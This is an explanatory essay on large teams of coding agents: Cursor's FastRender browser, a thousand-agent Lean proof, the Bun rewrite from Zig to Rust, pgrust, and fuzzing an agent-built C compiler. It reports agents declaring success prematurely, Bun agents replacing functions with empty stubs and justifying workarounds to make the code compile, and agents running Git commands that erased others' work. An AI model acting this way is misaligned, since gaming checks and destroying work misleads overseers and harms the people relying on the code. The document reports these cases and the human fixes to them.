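Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also tried a team of agents without a leader when building a web browser called FastRender, but gave up on the idea. The engineer in charge of the project was Wilson Lin.

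Lin's first attempt used a single agent, which lost track of its work and repeatedly declared success far too early. Lin then tried a group of agents with equal status that recorded their tasks in one shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, and that 20 agents got through about as much work as two or three.

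Carlini's locks probably caused less trouble than Cursor's because each one covered a single task. An agent that forgot to delete its claim held up only that task, whereas at Cursor a forgotten lock held up every agent. Lin replaced Cursor's locks with a system that rejected out-of-date changes, but the agents still preferred small, safe edits, and none took responsibility for the difficult parts.

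Cursor then divided the agents into planners, workers and a judge. Planners study the code and create tasks, and can appoint sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker completes one task without talking to other workers. At the end of each cycle, the judge decides whether the team should continue.

Lin needed several more attempts to get the roles right, which *Towards self-driving codebases* describes. When one agent made the whole plan in advance, the team had to wait for its slowest worker. When one agent both planned and supervised, it had too many duties and would go idle, do the coding itself or declare the project complete. The final design has only planners and workers. Lin removed the judge because it was unnecessary, and removed an "integrator" agent, which checked every change, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it. Each worker finishes by sending its planner a report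 that includes any concerns and departures from the task.

In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin estimates that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, roughly 300 to a machine. A status screen in the interview showed that one machine, working only on the code for page styling, had sent 12.9 billion tokens to the models in 46 hours, more than six times the input for the entire C compiler.

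The agents wrote over a million lines of code in about a week. According to Fortune (2026), Cursor's researchers answered "mostly yes" to the question of whether agents could keep such a project on course for days. But when Cursor published the code in January 2026, programmers noticed that its automatic build was failing and that it had no instructions for compiling. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor addressed both complaints within days. He followed the new instructions and got a working browser.

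The critics were right about the code as first published. Cursor's method also made a failing build likely, because Lin had deliberately let agents submit changes that did not compile, expecting another agent to repair them soon. Lin now recommends keeping a separate copy for release, in which an agent regularly cleans up a snapshot of the code.

The browser displayed Google's home page mostly correctly, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Willison's blog was readable, but a closing quotation mark appeared several times. Wikipedia and CNN were slow but usable. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, did not work because an agent had switched it off while others were still building support for it.

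The agents also did not build the browser engine entirely from scratch. They used existing libraries to draw graphics and arrange text, and another, Taffy, for two of the main methods of page layout, which is a central part of a browser engine. Lin had never told the agents which libraries to avoid, and a later run with an explicit list corrected this.

### Eighty times as many lines

An engineer known as embedding-shape was so annoyed by the publicity around FastRender that they built a browser with a single agent. Their browser had 20,000 lines of code, while FastRender had grown to about 1.6 million (Willison, 2026, *4 posts tagged “browser-challenge”*).

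The engineer embedding-shape allowed three days to build the browser, according to *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch in 20K LOC*. It had to run on Windows, macOS and Linux, and it could use what the operating system provides but no outside Rust libraries. The browser engine and its Linux version took about 14,000 lines of code, and Windows and macOS support took the other 6,000. embedding-shape gave the agent, Codex CLI, a file of requirements for the project and a general instruction file from earlier work.

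The small browser rendered Willison's blog with everything in the right place and drew the colour gradients and a subscription icon correctly, but one image was missing. It displayed that page about as well as FastRender did, with one-eightieth of the code.

Cursor's agents were attempting a much larger part of what a browser does, including a JavaScript engine, and a test on one blog wouldn't reveal most of it. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 79 of every 80 lines in FastRender were useless. But Lin also says that vague instructions led agents to work extensively on features that few pages use, and the code for those features adds to the line count. A simple line count also includes Taffy's source code, which the agents had copied into the project.

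An experienced engineer guided the single agent over three days, while nobody could steer Cursor's team of agents during a run except by stopping it. FastRender is better evidence about how long agents can work unsupervised than about how much code a browser needs.

Cursor's other projects are hard to assess for the same reason. The Decoder lists a Windows 7 emulator with 1.2 million lines and an Excel clone with 1.6 million. These line counts don't measure whether the emulator can start Windows or the spreadsheet can add up a column correctly. A line count can even fall as the code improves, as it did when Carlini's agent merged duplicate functions in the compiler.

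### From sixteen agents to a thousand

By November 2026, Anthropic was running much larger teams. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents wrote it in Lean, a programming language that verifies every step of a proof.

Each agent had its own virtual machine with no internet access, because a single shared machine had reached its limits at about 100 agents. The agents used a database to claim tasks and exchange notes, and a grader checked each proof they submitted to the shared Git repository. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the approach, and 47 smaller results it had already proved. No person directed the work, though the scaffold reminded the lead agent 19 times how much time was left.

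Anthropic's first version of the proof, in September, took a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days and ran to 13 million lines. The new version is about 1.9 million lines, a seventh as long. It used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the first version, and they would cost $80,000 at the public price of Fable 5.2. Both versions prove the same theorem and Lean checks both, so this comparison is even better evidence than the browsers that line counts don't measure achievement.

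The experiment, which Martin calls a toy experiment, is less useful for judging how much the extra agents helped. The second team also had a newer model and some results from the first proof, so the extra agents are only one of at least three possible causes of the time saved.

Proofs are also unusually easy to divide among agents. Once one agent has proved a statement, others can rely on it without knowing how the proof works, and replacing the proof with a shorter one breaks nothing. Ordinary software has no such guarantee, so a thousand agents would probably not build a browser as smoothly as they built this proof.

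Operating systems are closer to ordinary software. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* credits Anthropic's new models with building one from scratch, but that could mean anything from a program that starts and prints a line to a usable system. A project by the programmer Matt Suiche shows how wide that gap is. In *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*, he reports that the earlier model Fable 5 wrote a bootable kernel from scratch, modelled on that of Windows, in 38 minutes of active work. Getting it to run real Windows programs took another eight days, mostly with Opus 4.8. Even then, he explains in *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, it could run a few small utilities such as sort.exe, but the Windows command prompt opened and could not execute arbitrary commands.

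### How to split the work

The successful teams divided their work into pieces that an agent could check separately. In the compiler, these pieces were failing tests and later individual files, and in the proof they were statements. Identifying such pieces before deciding how many agents to run would probably help anyone planning a similar project.

Whether a team needs a leader seems to depend on how obvious it is what needs doing. Carlini's agents managed without one while a list of failing tests supplied their tasks. Cursor had no complete list of what its browser still lacked, and its agents, which had equal status, avoided the hard parts until planners assigned them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that agents cooperate well when they can treat each other as tools, with a defined request and result, but struggle as long-lived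 equals without a clear hierarchy. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) report that a better team structure raised the score of the same ten agents by up to 13 percentage points on a test called ProgramLab.

The program's structure also matters. FastRender began as one large unit, and hundreds of agents compiling it at once overloaded the machine's disk. A later run reorganised it into self-contained parts. The code was badly broken for a few days, but afterwards the team worked several times faster because agents spent far less time waiting for it to compile. Lin also found that planners asked for "many tasks" produced only a few, while asking for 20 to 100 tasks worked as intended.

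### When more agents stop helping

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in teams of computers for decades. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, found that teams of language models follow the same classical laws, with limits that depend on the structure of the task. The best known of these laws is Amdahl's law. If a fraction *s* of a job must happen in sequence, *n* workers can finish it at most 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*) times as fast as one.

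If a tenth of a job must be done in sequence, 16 agents can finish it at most 6.4 times as fast as one agent, and 1,000 agents at most 9.9 times as fast. Cursor's 20 agents had the throughput of two or three, as if 30–47% of their work had to be done in sequence. Most of that was time spent waiting for the lock. The formula also overestimates the speedup because it ignores the time agents spend merging changes and repairing each other's mistakes.

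Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on 50 web applications. In each team, a lead agent could use up to five subagents at once. The score is the average share of tests passed, and costs are per application.

| Model and reasoning effort | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22, 12 minutes | 84.9%, $3.07, 12 minutes |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82, 38 minutes | 90.4%, $8.54, 28 minutes |
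| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, $4.08, 20 minutes | 91.2%, $9.10, 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77, 75 minutes | 93.2%, $122, 174 minutes |

Only the first team's improvement was statistically significant. GPT 6 Sol gained more from thinking harder alone than from working in a team at medium effort, though thinking harder also cost more and took three times as long. Most of the teams' extra cost came from each subagent repeatedly rereading the specification and its own working notes.

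The Opus teams were slower than single agents because the lead usually had them build and test in successive waves, which left less to do in parallel. Vals AI ran each setup only once. A single agent could finish these applications in little more than an hour, so the results are a good reason not to use a team for a small job, but they are weak evidence about a project that would take one agent several months.

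Teams of agents face another difficulty when the agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who each had their own agent but shared something, such as a budget. In all four environments, the group did worse than when one agent served everyone. A company whose programmers each use their own agent on the same codebase may have a similar problem, even if every agent is competent.

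### How to stop agents undoing each other's changes

All three large teams gave each agent its own copy of the code, which prevents agents from editing the same file at the same time. Problems can still arise when the agents combine their changes. Cursor had few direct conflicts because its planners gave agents tasks that rarely overlapped. But two changes can merge without a conflict and still be incompatible, for example if one alters a date format and the other depends on the old one.

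Carlini and Lin seem to disagree about how strictly to check agents' changes. Carlini tightened the checks so that new changes could not break existing code. Lin tried requiring every change to be fully correct, but found that a single typo could halt the whole team because agents left their own tasks to work on the same error. After Lin loosened the rule, there was a small, steady number of errors, which other agents soon fixed.

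Lin and Carlini were mostly dealing with different errors. Lin's examples are syntax errors and changed function names, which the compiler reports the next time anyone builds the program. Carlini's problem was that existing features stopped working. A program with such a fault can still compile, and no agent will repair it unless a test reveals it.

A sensible compromise is to allow brief compilation errors in the shared working copy but require every regression test to pass before a snapshot reaches the release copy. Each repair should also add a test that fails if another agent later undoes the repair. Duplicate functions also need attention, because an agent may fix a bug in one copy and leave it in the other.

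## Translating an existing system into another language

Agents porting a program to another language have much less to work out than Cursor's agents, which had to determine what their browser still lacked. In a port, each file of the original program is a ready-made task and shows what the new file has to do. The best-documented port by agents is that of Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the language Zig. In May 2026, agents running Claude translated it into Rust in 11 days.

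Most of the details come from Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), and Sumner has an interest in the result. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and whose Claude Code runs on Bun. The port used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Few other teams could match these conditions, because Sumner knew the code intimately, had early access to a very strong model and, as Willison points out, did not have to pay for its tokens.

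### Why Sumner wanted Rust

In Zig, programmers must write the instructions that release memory a program no longer needs. If they forget one, the program can use more and more memory (a leak). If the program releases the same memory twice, or uses it after releasing it, it can crash or corrupt its data. Bun was especially prone to these mistakes because its code had to keep track of both Zig's manual system and JavaScript's automatic one.

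Rust releases memory automatically when the variable that owns it goes out of scope, and the compiler rejects most code that could use the memory afterwards. Programmers can switch off some of this protection by marking code as "unsafe".

Sumner originally planned to enforce stricter rules in the Zig code. He estimated that porting the code by hand would take three engineers about a year, with no time for other fixes or features.

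### The port, step by step

Sumner decided to translate everything at once and to keep the Rust as close to the Zig as possible, leaving improvements for later. The agents therefore had few design decisions to make, and a person could compare the two versions side by side.

1. Sumner spent three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a porting guide. According to Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, it had about 600 lines. One rule banned Rust's built-in asynchronous functions, because Bun schedules its own work.
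2. Agents read every field of every data structure and worked out how long its memory had to remain valid. Rust often needs this stated in the code, but the Zig code had left it unwritten. Reviewing agents checked the answers, which went into a table for the translators to consult.
3. Agents translated three files as a trial, and reviewers compared the results with the originals and the guide.
4. Agents then translated all 1,448 files. At the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and none of the code worked yet.
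5. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors. A script grouped them by package and file, and 64 agents worked through the list.
6. Agents got Bun to start, then to run its main commands, and finally to pass its test suite. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

The first attempt at step 4 went wrong within two minutes. Several agents shared one copy of the code, and some ran Git commands that set aside or erased the others' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies. Later, when told to make the code compile, agents replaced troublesome functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify other workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. In both cases Sumner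 changed the instructions that produced the code, which is more practical than correcting a million lines by hand.

Bun's tests are in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they worked on the Rust version without changes. On one Linux system the suite had 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after it passed the suite on all six platforms with no tests skipped or deleted.

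### Reviewers that saw only the change

Usually one agent wrote a piece of code, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers were also Claude, but each worked in its own context window and received the change without the writer's reasoning. Each was told to assume that the code was wrong and find out why. During the translation itself, reviewers also checked the new file against the Zig original.

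One bug they caught concerned pipes, the channels through which Bun exchanges data with other programs. To close a pipe, Bun hands it to a library called libuv, which keeps the address of the pipe's memory, finishes closing the pipe a moment later, and then calls a function that releases the memory. In the translated code, the variable that owned the pipe went out of scope right after the handover, so Rust released the memory while libuv still needed it. The later call would then have released it a second time.

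The code compiled and looked plausible. Similar lines would have been correct in Zig, because Zig releases memory only when the programmer requests it. The automatic clean-up that Sumner wanted from Rust caused the kind of bug it was meant to prevent. The fix was a single function call that stops Rust from releasing the memory.

Sumner published three examples of bugs that the reviewers caught and says there were many more, but doesn't estimate how many they missed. The writer and reviewers ran on the same model, so they may miss some of the same bugs. Giving the reviewers a fresh context window removes the writer's bias toward its own solution, but doesn't add knowledge that the model lacks.

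### What it cost and what got through

The port replaced 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and added just over a million lines in 6,778 commits (recorded changes). It used 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 72 billion of cached input and 690 million of output, which cost about $165,000 at list prices. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, the same tokens would cost about $89,000, mostly because cached input is now cheaper. Neither figure includes Sumner's time monitoring the agents for most of the 11 days.

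By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, all of which the team fixed. Most came from code that looked almost identical in the two languages but behaved differently, as in the calculator's division of −7 by 2.

- One line checked that a file had joined the list of files to reload. The same line also added the file to the list. In Zig it ran in every version of Bun. The Rust equivalent runs only in test versions, so in released versions some pages stopped reloading properly.
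- A Zig function ignored an odd byte at the end of certain text files. Its Rust replacement crashed on it.
- An agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048, which lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

In the last case, the port had also copied an old mistake in the Zig code that let the program write one place past the end of a list. The lower limit made it possible to trigger that mistake. Rust stopped the program, whereas the Zig version, as Bun had compiled it for macOS and Linux, would have overwritten other data without warning.

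### Kelley's objections

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, responded the next day in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). Kelley admits having doubted that the technology could do the rewrite and accepts that it did, but disputes much of Sumner's account. Kelley isn't a neutral critic either, because relations between Zig and Bun had broken down and Kelley had long thought Bun's code was poor.

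Kelley asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of "unreviewed slop". "Unreviewed" is unfair, since two agents checked each piece and Sumner read much of the code, though no person read all of it. Kelley's point about the tests is stronger, since the suite missed all 19 regressions. Sumner did not rely on the suite alone, but passing it was the main condition for merging.

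Sumner measured a 2–5% speed improvement and credits it to link-time optimisation, which lets a compiler optimise across the boundary between Rust and Bun's C++ code. Kelley replies that Zig has offered link-time optimisation for as long as Bun has existed. Neither published a test of the Zig version with that optimisation switched on, so the improvement may not have required Rust.

Sumner writes that Bun's team fuzzed the Zig version around the clock, while Kelley says the team told Zig's developers that it wasn't fuzzing anything. Both accounts could be true of different periods, but neither gives dates.

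Kelley also objects to the section of Sumner's post that credits the new version with a smaller program file, and Sumner's own figures support the objection. The Linux file shrank from 88 to 70 MB, but only 6.8 MB of the reduction came from the initial port, and Sumner attributes those savings largely to Bun's overuse of one Zig feature. Kelley says Zig's developers had warned Bun about it for years. Kelley also notes that Sumner says nothing about compilation speed, so there is no figure for Bun in Rust to compare with the Zig compiler, which has about 600,000 lines and compiles from scratch in 16 seconds.

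Kelley argues that teams fix bugs mainly by spending time on them, and that Bun's team had always hurried on to the next feature. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) points out that the team could have restructured the Zig code instead of translating it to Rust, and that nobody knows which would have been cheaper.

Sumner's best evidence for Rust is a memory leak of about 3 MB each time a program ran the bundling function in the Zig version of Bun. After 2,000 calls, the last Zig version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version 609 MB. The team had tried to fix the leak in Zig but never merged the fix, because it was harder to be confident in the change without automatic clean-up. Rust made the fix easier for Bun's team, though a team with more time or stricter habits might have managed it in Zig.

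### The stable release and after

Claude Code began using the Rust version of Bun on 17 June, two months before the stable release. Willison confirmed this by searching his own copy of Claude Code, which contained the names of 563 Rust source files. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Anthropic would probably have noticed a serious fault quickly, because so many people use Claude Code every day. But it is only one program, and it may never use large parts of Bun.

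Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, was an early outside user of the Rust version. Its engineers had struggled with memory leaks and with database connections that did not recover after a pause, and the Rust version handled both. They found the new code easier to contribute to, but warned that the team still had to audit the unsafe code and review the translation in pieces small enough for a person to understand.

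Sumner had announced the stable version, Bun 1.4, for 7 July, but it came out on 20 August. Just before the release, a user named Piirainen published a complaint, *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, in which he listed the missed dates and counted more than 5,000 open pull requests (proposed changes). In the preceding month, the project's bot had made 15,800 commits and Sumner 790. The 11-day translation took about three and a half months to become a release, though the team added many features in that time.

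The release notes, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), list much larger improvements than Sumner had reported in July. Web servers need 13–48% less memory under load, "hello world" programs start about twice as fast on Linux, and an idle server uses a fifth as much processor time as before. According to the notes, much of this comes from changes in how Bun allocates memory and how often the JavaScript engine frees unused memory, which are separate from the change of language. The program file shrank on Linux and Windows but grew by about 1 MB on macOS.

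*Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026), released on 4 September, fixed 202 issues and further reduced idle memory. After a period of load and three minutes of rest, a Next.js server used 1,303 MB in the last Zig version, 222 MB in 1.4.0 and 142 MB in 1.4.1. A day later, *Bun v1.4.2* (dylan, 2026) fixed two regressions, a hang and two kinds of crash. At least one of the regressions came from the 1.4.1 update rather than the port. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) fixed another 166 issues in October and added a type checker ported from Microsoft's.

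These fixes include old bugs and missing features, and the notes generally don't identify which faults came from the translation, so the total can't be used as the number of bugs in the port. Users' reports have the same problem. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a post on a Japanese programming blog, describes four things that broke when its author moved a project from Bun 1.3.14 to 1.4.4. One was a settings file that the old version accepted but the new, stricter version rejected. All four look like changes in Bun's rules and may not be translation errors.

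### How much unsafe code remained

The Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* explains that Rust's "unsafe" keyword permits operations such as following a raw memory address. The programmer, rather than the compiler, must make sure these operations are correct. A Rust port that stays close to the original Zig code needs many of them.

Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (May 2026) counted 13,365 `unsafe` blocks. It estimated that the team could replace about 9,300 with safe code but would have to keep about 4,000, mostly where Bun calls C or C++ libraries. In July, Sumner still counted about 13,000 uses of the `unsafe` keyword, covering about 27,000 of 780,000 lines (3.5%). That appears to be the latest published count, so it is unclear how much of the planned reduction the team had completed by the stable release.

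Having only a small share of unsafe code is a considerable improvement on Zig, where the compiler enforced no such boundary and a memory error could be anywhere. But the count leaves out two sources of risk. Bun still depends on C and C++ code, including its JavaScript engine, which Rust's compiler does not check. Some functions that the port presented as safe were also unsafe. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes one that could return a reference to memory the program had already released, without the caller writing "unsafe" anywhere. The proposed repair was to mark the function as unsafe, which labels it accurately but raises the count.

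When Bun's team cleaned up the code in June, it left 101 marked tasks for later, several of them about which part of the program owns a piece of memory. The team wanted to review these changes one at a time, which seems wise, since a mistake could bring back the crashes that the port was supposed to end.

### Four attempts at PostgreSQL

PostgreSQL is a widely used database, written in C over several decades. In April 2026, Michael Malis, who had managed very large PostgreSQL installations, began using agents to rewrite it in Rust under the name pgrust. *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?*, a critical review, describes two attempts, a clean-room rebuild that failed and then a translation that succeeded in 13 days. Malis's own history, *Postgres in Rust* on malisper.me, describes four attempts, the first of which was not a true clean-room rebuild.

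| Attempt | Method | Result | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | New design, one feature at a time | 96% of regression tests, then abandoned | $1,600 |
| 2 | Automatic translation with the tool c2rust | All tests passed, but the code was nearly impossible to improve | Not given |
| 3 | Agents rewrote the output of c2rust package by package | The packages did not fit together | $50,000 |
| 4 | Similar to 3, with earlier checks on how packages connect | All tests passed | $50,000 |

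In the first attempt, Malis designed a new database with the same main parts as PostgreSQL, and OpenAI's Codex planned and wrote each part. Codex could read the PostgreSQL source while it planned, but the agents did not follow the old code's structure, so this was much closer to a rebuild than to a port.

Progress was fast at first. According to the front page of malisper's *pgrust*, the project passed about 34% of PostgreSQL's regression tests in April and 96% by May. malisper.me's *pgrust update at 67 postgres compatibility and accelerating* reports that a week after announcing the project, Malis had eight Codex accounts and 450,000 lines of code, and his code passed about two-thirds of the test queries.

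The remaining tests mostly involved the planner, the 50,000 lines of PostgreSQL that determine how to fetch the data for a query. If a user asks for the names of everyone over 30, PostgreSQL plans one step, a scan of the table with the age condition attached. Malis's version used three nested steps. Both can give the right answer, but each PostgreSQL function that expects the single step might now receive any of the three. There were dozens of such differences, and Malis concluded that fixing them all was infeasible. Malis also suspected similar problems in backups and replication, which keeps copies of a database in sync.

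A 96% pass rate on the suite's 46,066 queries leaves roughly 1,800 failures, which came from decisions made near the start of the project. The pass rate is therefore a poor guide to how hard the remaining work will be.

### What the successful port passed

The fourth and final version took 13 days in June and 7,103 commits. The critic counts 2.4 million lines of Rust and Malis 1.8 million, probably because they counted differently. The critic's table lists Claude Fable 5 as the model, but Malis says Fable wrote only about the first 50,000 lines before it became unavailable, and Claude Opus did most of the work. The agents also had the code from the three earlier attempts and a record of their problems. The whole effort, including those attempts, took about three months and $100,000.

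The test result seems genuine. The critic had Claude compare 18 of the project's test files with PostgreSQL's official ones, and they matched exactly. But the public test script runs its programs one at a time, whereas PostgreSQL's own script runs many at once. The public script also turns off fsync, the operation that forces data onto the disk so that it survives a power cut. That is normal for this kind of test, but it means the run can't show whether the database keeps its data after a crash, which is one of the main reasons to use PostgreSQL.

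PostgreSQL has a separate suite, the isolation tests, that checks what happens when several users change the same data at once. The critic notes that pgrust's standard script omits these tests. malisper.me's *pgrust passes 100% of the Postgres regression tests* says that pgrust passes them too, so the objection is that outsiders have to set up the run themselves. When the critic looked, the repository also didn't test later changes automatically.

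In the same launch statement, Malis wrote that pgrust was not ready for production, not optimised for speed and not compatible with existing PostgreSQL extensions. It was about eight times slower than PostgreSQL. The automatic translation from the second attempt had been similar in speed to PostgreSQL, so the slowdown came from rewriting the code in a more natural Rust style.

Malis then spent another $200,000 on a faster version. malisper.me's *Rebuilding Postgres for 300x faster analytics* reports that the version released in August is 30% faster than PostgreSQL on ordinary transactions and 300 times faster on a benchmark of large analytical queries. The project had redesigned the query engine by then, so these results don't measure the port itself.

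### Why a port is easier than a rebuild

Long-lived programs contain many lines whose purpose is no longer obvious. Suppose a database once lost data because a disk reported an error and then reported success on a retry, so a programmer added a line that stops the program after the first error. No test covers that line because nobody had a convenient way to simulate the faulty disk. An agent that ports the file will copy the line without knowing why it is there, but an agent that rebuilds the database from its manual and tests has no reason to write it. The rebuilt program will pass every test but could lose data if a disk fails in the same way.

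The critic of pgrust argues that PostgreSQL's odd-looking checks were often added after past failures, so a translation keeps them while a fresh design loses them. Translation also keeps old bugs, as it did with Bun's file names. It doesn't preserve the reasons for each fix, which are in mailing lists and the memories of PostgreSQL's developers. Those reasons matter more for changing the program, as Malis wants to do, than for running it.

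A port is also easier to check. When a translated file behaves strangely, an agent can compare it with the original file. A rebuild with a different structure may have no matching file, so the agent has to look for the cause by observing how the program behaves.

According to Gergely, a port needs not only source code but also an engineer who knows the program very well, an extremely good test suite and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens without knowing whether the attempt will work. Bun had all of these, as well as a team that would repair its own product afterwards. The critic considers that team decisive, because pgrust started with PostgreSQL's code but not its developers or users.

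### Why pgrust is not a controlled experiment

Porting may not explain all of the difference between pgrust's first and fourth attempts, because Malis also changed the model, from Codex to Claude, and moved from separate sessions to coordinated teams of agents. The fourth attempt also cost about thirty times as much and came after two months of practice. With a stronger model and $50,000, the first design might have worked, though Malis's description of the planner makes that doubtful.

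The second attempt is better evidence. It used c2rust, which translates C into Rust by fixed rules, without a language model. Within two days, the output passed every test that the agents had spent a month trying to pass. Hardly anyone would want to maintain that output, which was 5.3 million lines of unsafe Rust, but it shows that PostgreSQL's source code was enough to reproduce the tested behaviour. The agents' contribution in the fourth attempt was therefore to make the code readable and safer without losing that behaviour.

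The third attempt shows that having the source is not enough for that second job. Rust does not let two packages depend on each other, but PostgreSQL's parts do so constantly. Bun's agents met the same obstacle and decided where the tangled code should go before they fixed the compiler errors. Malis's agents instead put connectors between the packages and planned to join them at the end. By then, different agents had translated the same type of data in different ways, and about 10,000 connectors did not fit. Fable could not repair them either.

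For the fourth attempt, Malis joined the connectors as early as possible and had agents check for mismatches throughout. The third and fourth attempts ported the same program, cost about the same and relied largely on the same model, so they offer the project's closest thing to a fair comparison. The fourth team could learn from the third team's code and mistakes, but checking the connections early probably made the difference.

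## Checking what the test suite leaves out

When pgrust first passed all of PostgreSQL's regression tests, it was much slower than PostgreSQL, and the tests had not checked whether its data would survive a power cut. A test suite only samples a program's behaviour, so passing it usually doesn't show how the program handles other inputs or hostile users, or how fast it runs.

A test suite gives less information about a program's error rate once an agent has used it to fix the program. Suppose a new program is wrong on 2% of inputs, and its suite has 500 tests chosen at random from those inputs. About 10 tests fail, which gives a fair estimate of the error rate. The agent then works until all 500 pass. The error rate may now be close to zero if the agent fixed the underlying causes, but it is still nearly 2% if the agent patched each failing input separately. Both versions pass every test in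 the suite, so only new tests can distinguish them.

### Fuzzing the C compiler

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on large numbers of generated inputs. For a compiler, each input is itself a program. Carlini's C compiler did very well on standard test suites but worse on generated programs. According to a GitHub issue, it got 14 of 101 programs from the generator Csmith wrong, and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. John Regehr (2026), whose research group made both generators, saw the issue and tested the compiler himself in March.

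The errors were miscompilations, in which the compiler reports no problem but the compiled program behaves in a way the C standard doesn't allow. Detecting one requires an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the program's output is correct. YARPGen can predict what each program it generates should print. Csmith can't, so its users rely on differential testing. They compile the same program with two compilers, or with one compiler's optimisations on and then off, and compare the results. If the results differ, at least one is wrong, but matching results can still both be wrong in the same way.

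A generated program is usually far too long to see which part caused the error. Regehr therefore used a test-case reducer, C-Vise, which repeatedly removes or simplifies pieces of the program and keeps each change only if the error remains. This typically leaves a few lines. One of the reduced programs divided 3,357,492,005 by 3, discarded the remainder and printed the result. It should have printed 1,119,164,001, but it didn't when compiled with Carlini's compiler.

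The program stores the large number as an unsigned 32-bit integer, which can hold values up to 4,294,967,295. A signed 32-bit integer only goes up to 2,147,483,647, so the same 32 bits read as signed would mean −937,475,291. Regehr doesn't match each reduced program to a fix, but one fix seems to fit this case. The compiler had a fast division method that works only for numbers in the signed range, and it wrongly treated many unsigned numbers as if they were in that range. A test that divided 300 by 3 would have passed because 300 is in the signed range.

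Regehr gave Codex only the reduced programs and a pair of good compilers to compare against, and asked it to fix each bug and add a regression test. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs found no miscompilations. Regehr then switched to Csmith, and about 200,000 more programs found none either.

The Csmith result is more persuasive. Regehr had found all 11 bugs with YARPGen, so Csmith's programs were held-out tests that had not guided the repairs. The GitHub issue had reported failures in about 14% of them. Codex must therefore have fixed causes that affected both generators' programs, not just the examples it received.

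The loop still needed supervision. One reduced program contained undefined behaviour, meaning the C standard permits any result, so there was no bug to fix. Codex tried to fix one anyway and went badly wrong. Regehr noticed and threw the work away, but an agent running the loop alone might have kept it.

Regehr's verdict on the compiler is mixed. He thinks a great many programmers could not write one this capable in six months. A modest set of repairs was also enough to make it work on other programs, which would not have been possible if it had been too specialised to its original tests.

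But he considers the bugs basic, the kind a person would make by implementing C without reading the standard closely. He doesn't think his group ever found such a bug in GCC, and it found perhaps one or two in Clang, another major compiler, when Clang was very new. He also says Carlini's compiler doesn't optimise and isn't even a useful prototype to people who work on production compilers.

According to Codex's summaries, at least seven of the 11 bugs were in steps meant to make the compiled program faster. The compiler's attempts at optimisation therefore introduced bugs, even though the programs it produced were still slow.

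### What 200,000 clean runs establish

A clean run limits how often the compiler can be failing. If a fraction *p* of a generator's programs trigger a miscompilation, the chance that *n* independent programs all compile correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 200,000 runs, the limit is 0.0015%, or about one program in 67,000. If 101 programs had all run cleanly, the limit would have been about 3%.

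The limit applies only to programs like the ones in the run. Csmith and YARPGen generate programs in only a subset of C, and Regehr has no doubt that the compiler has more basic bugs outside that subset. A compiler could compile 200,000 Csmith programs correctly and still fail on a real project that uses a feature Csmith never generates.

The rule also requires independent inputs. Many popular fuzzers build new inputs by altering earlier ones that reached new parts of the code, so their inputs aren't independent. This finds bugs faster, but dividing three by the number of runs no longer gives a valid limit.

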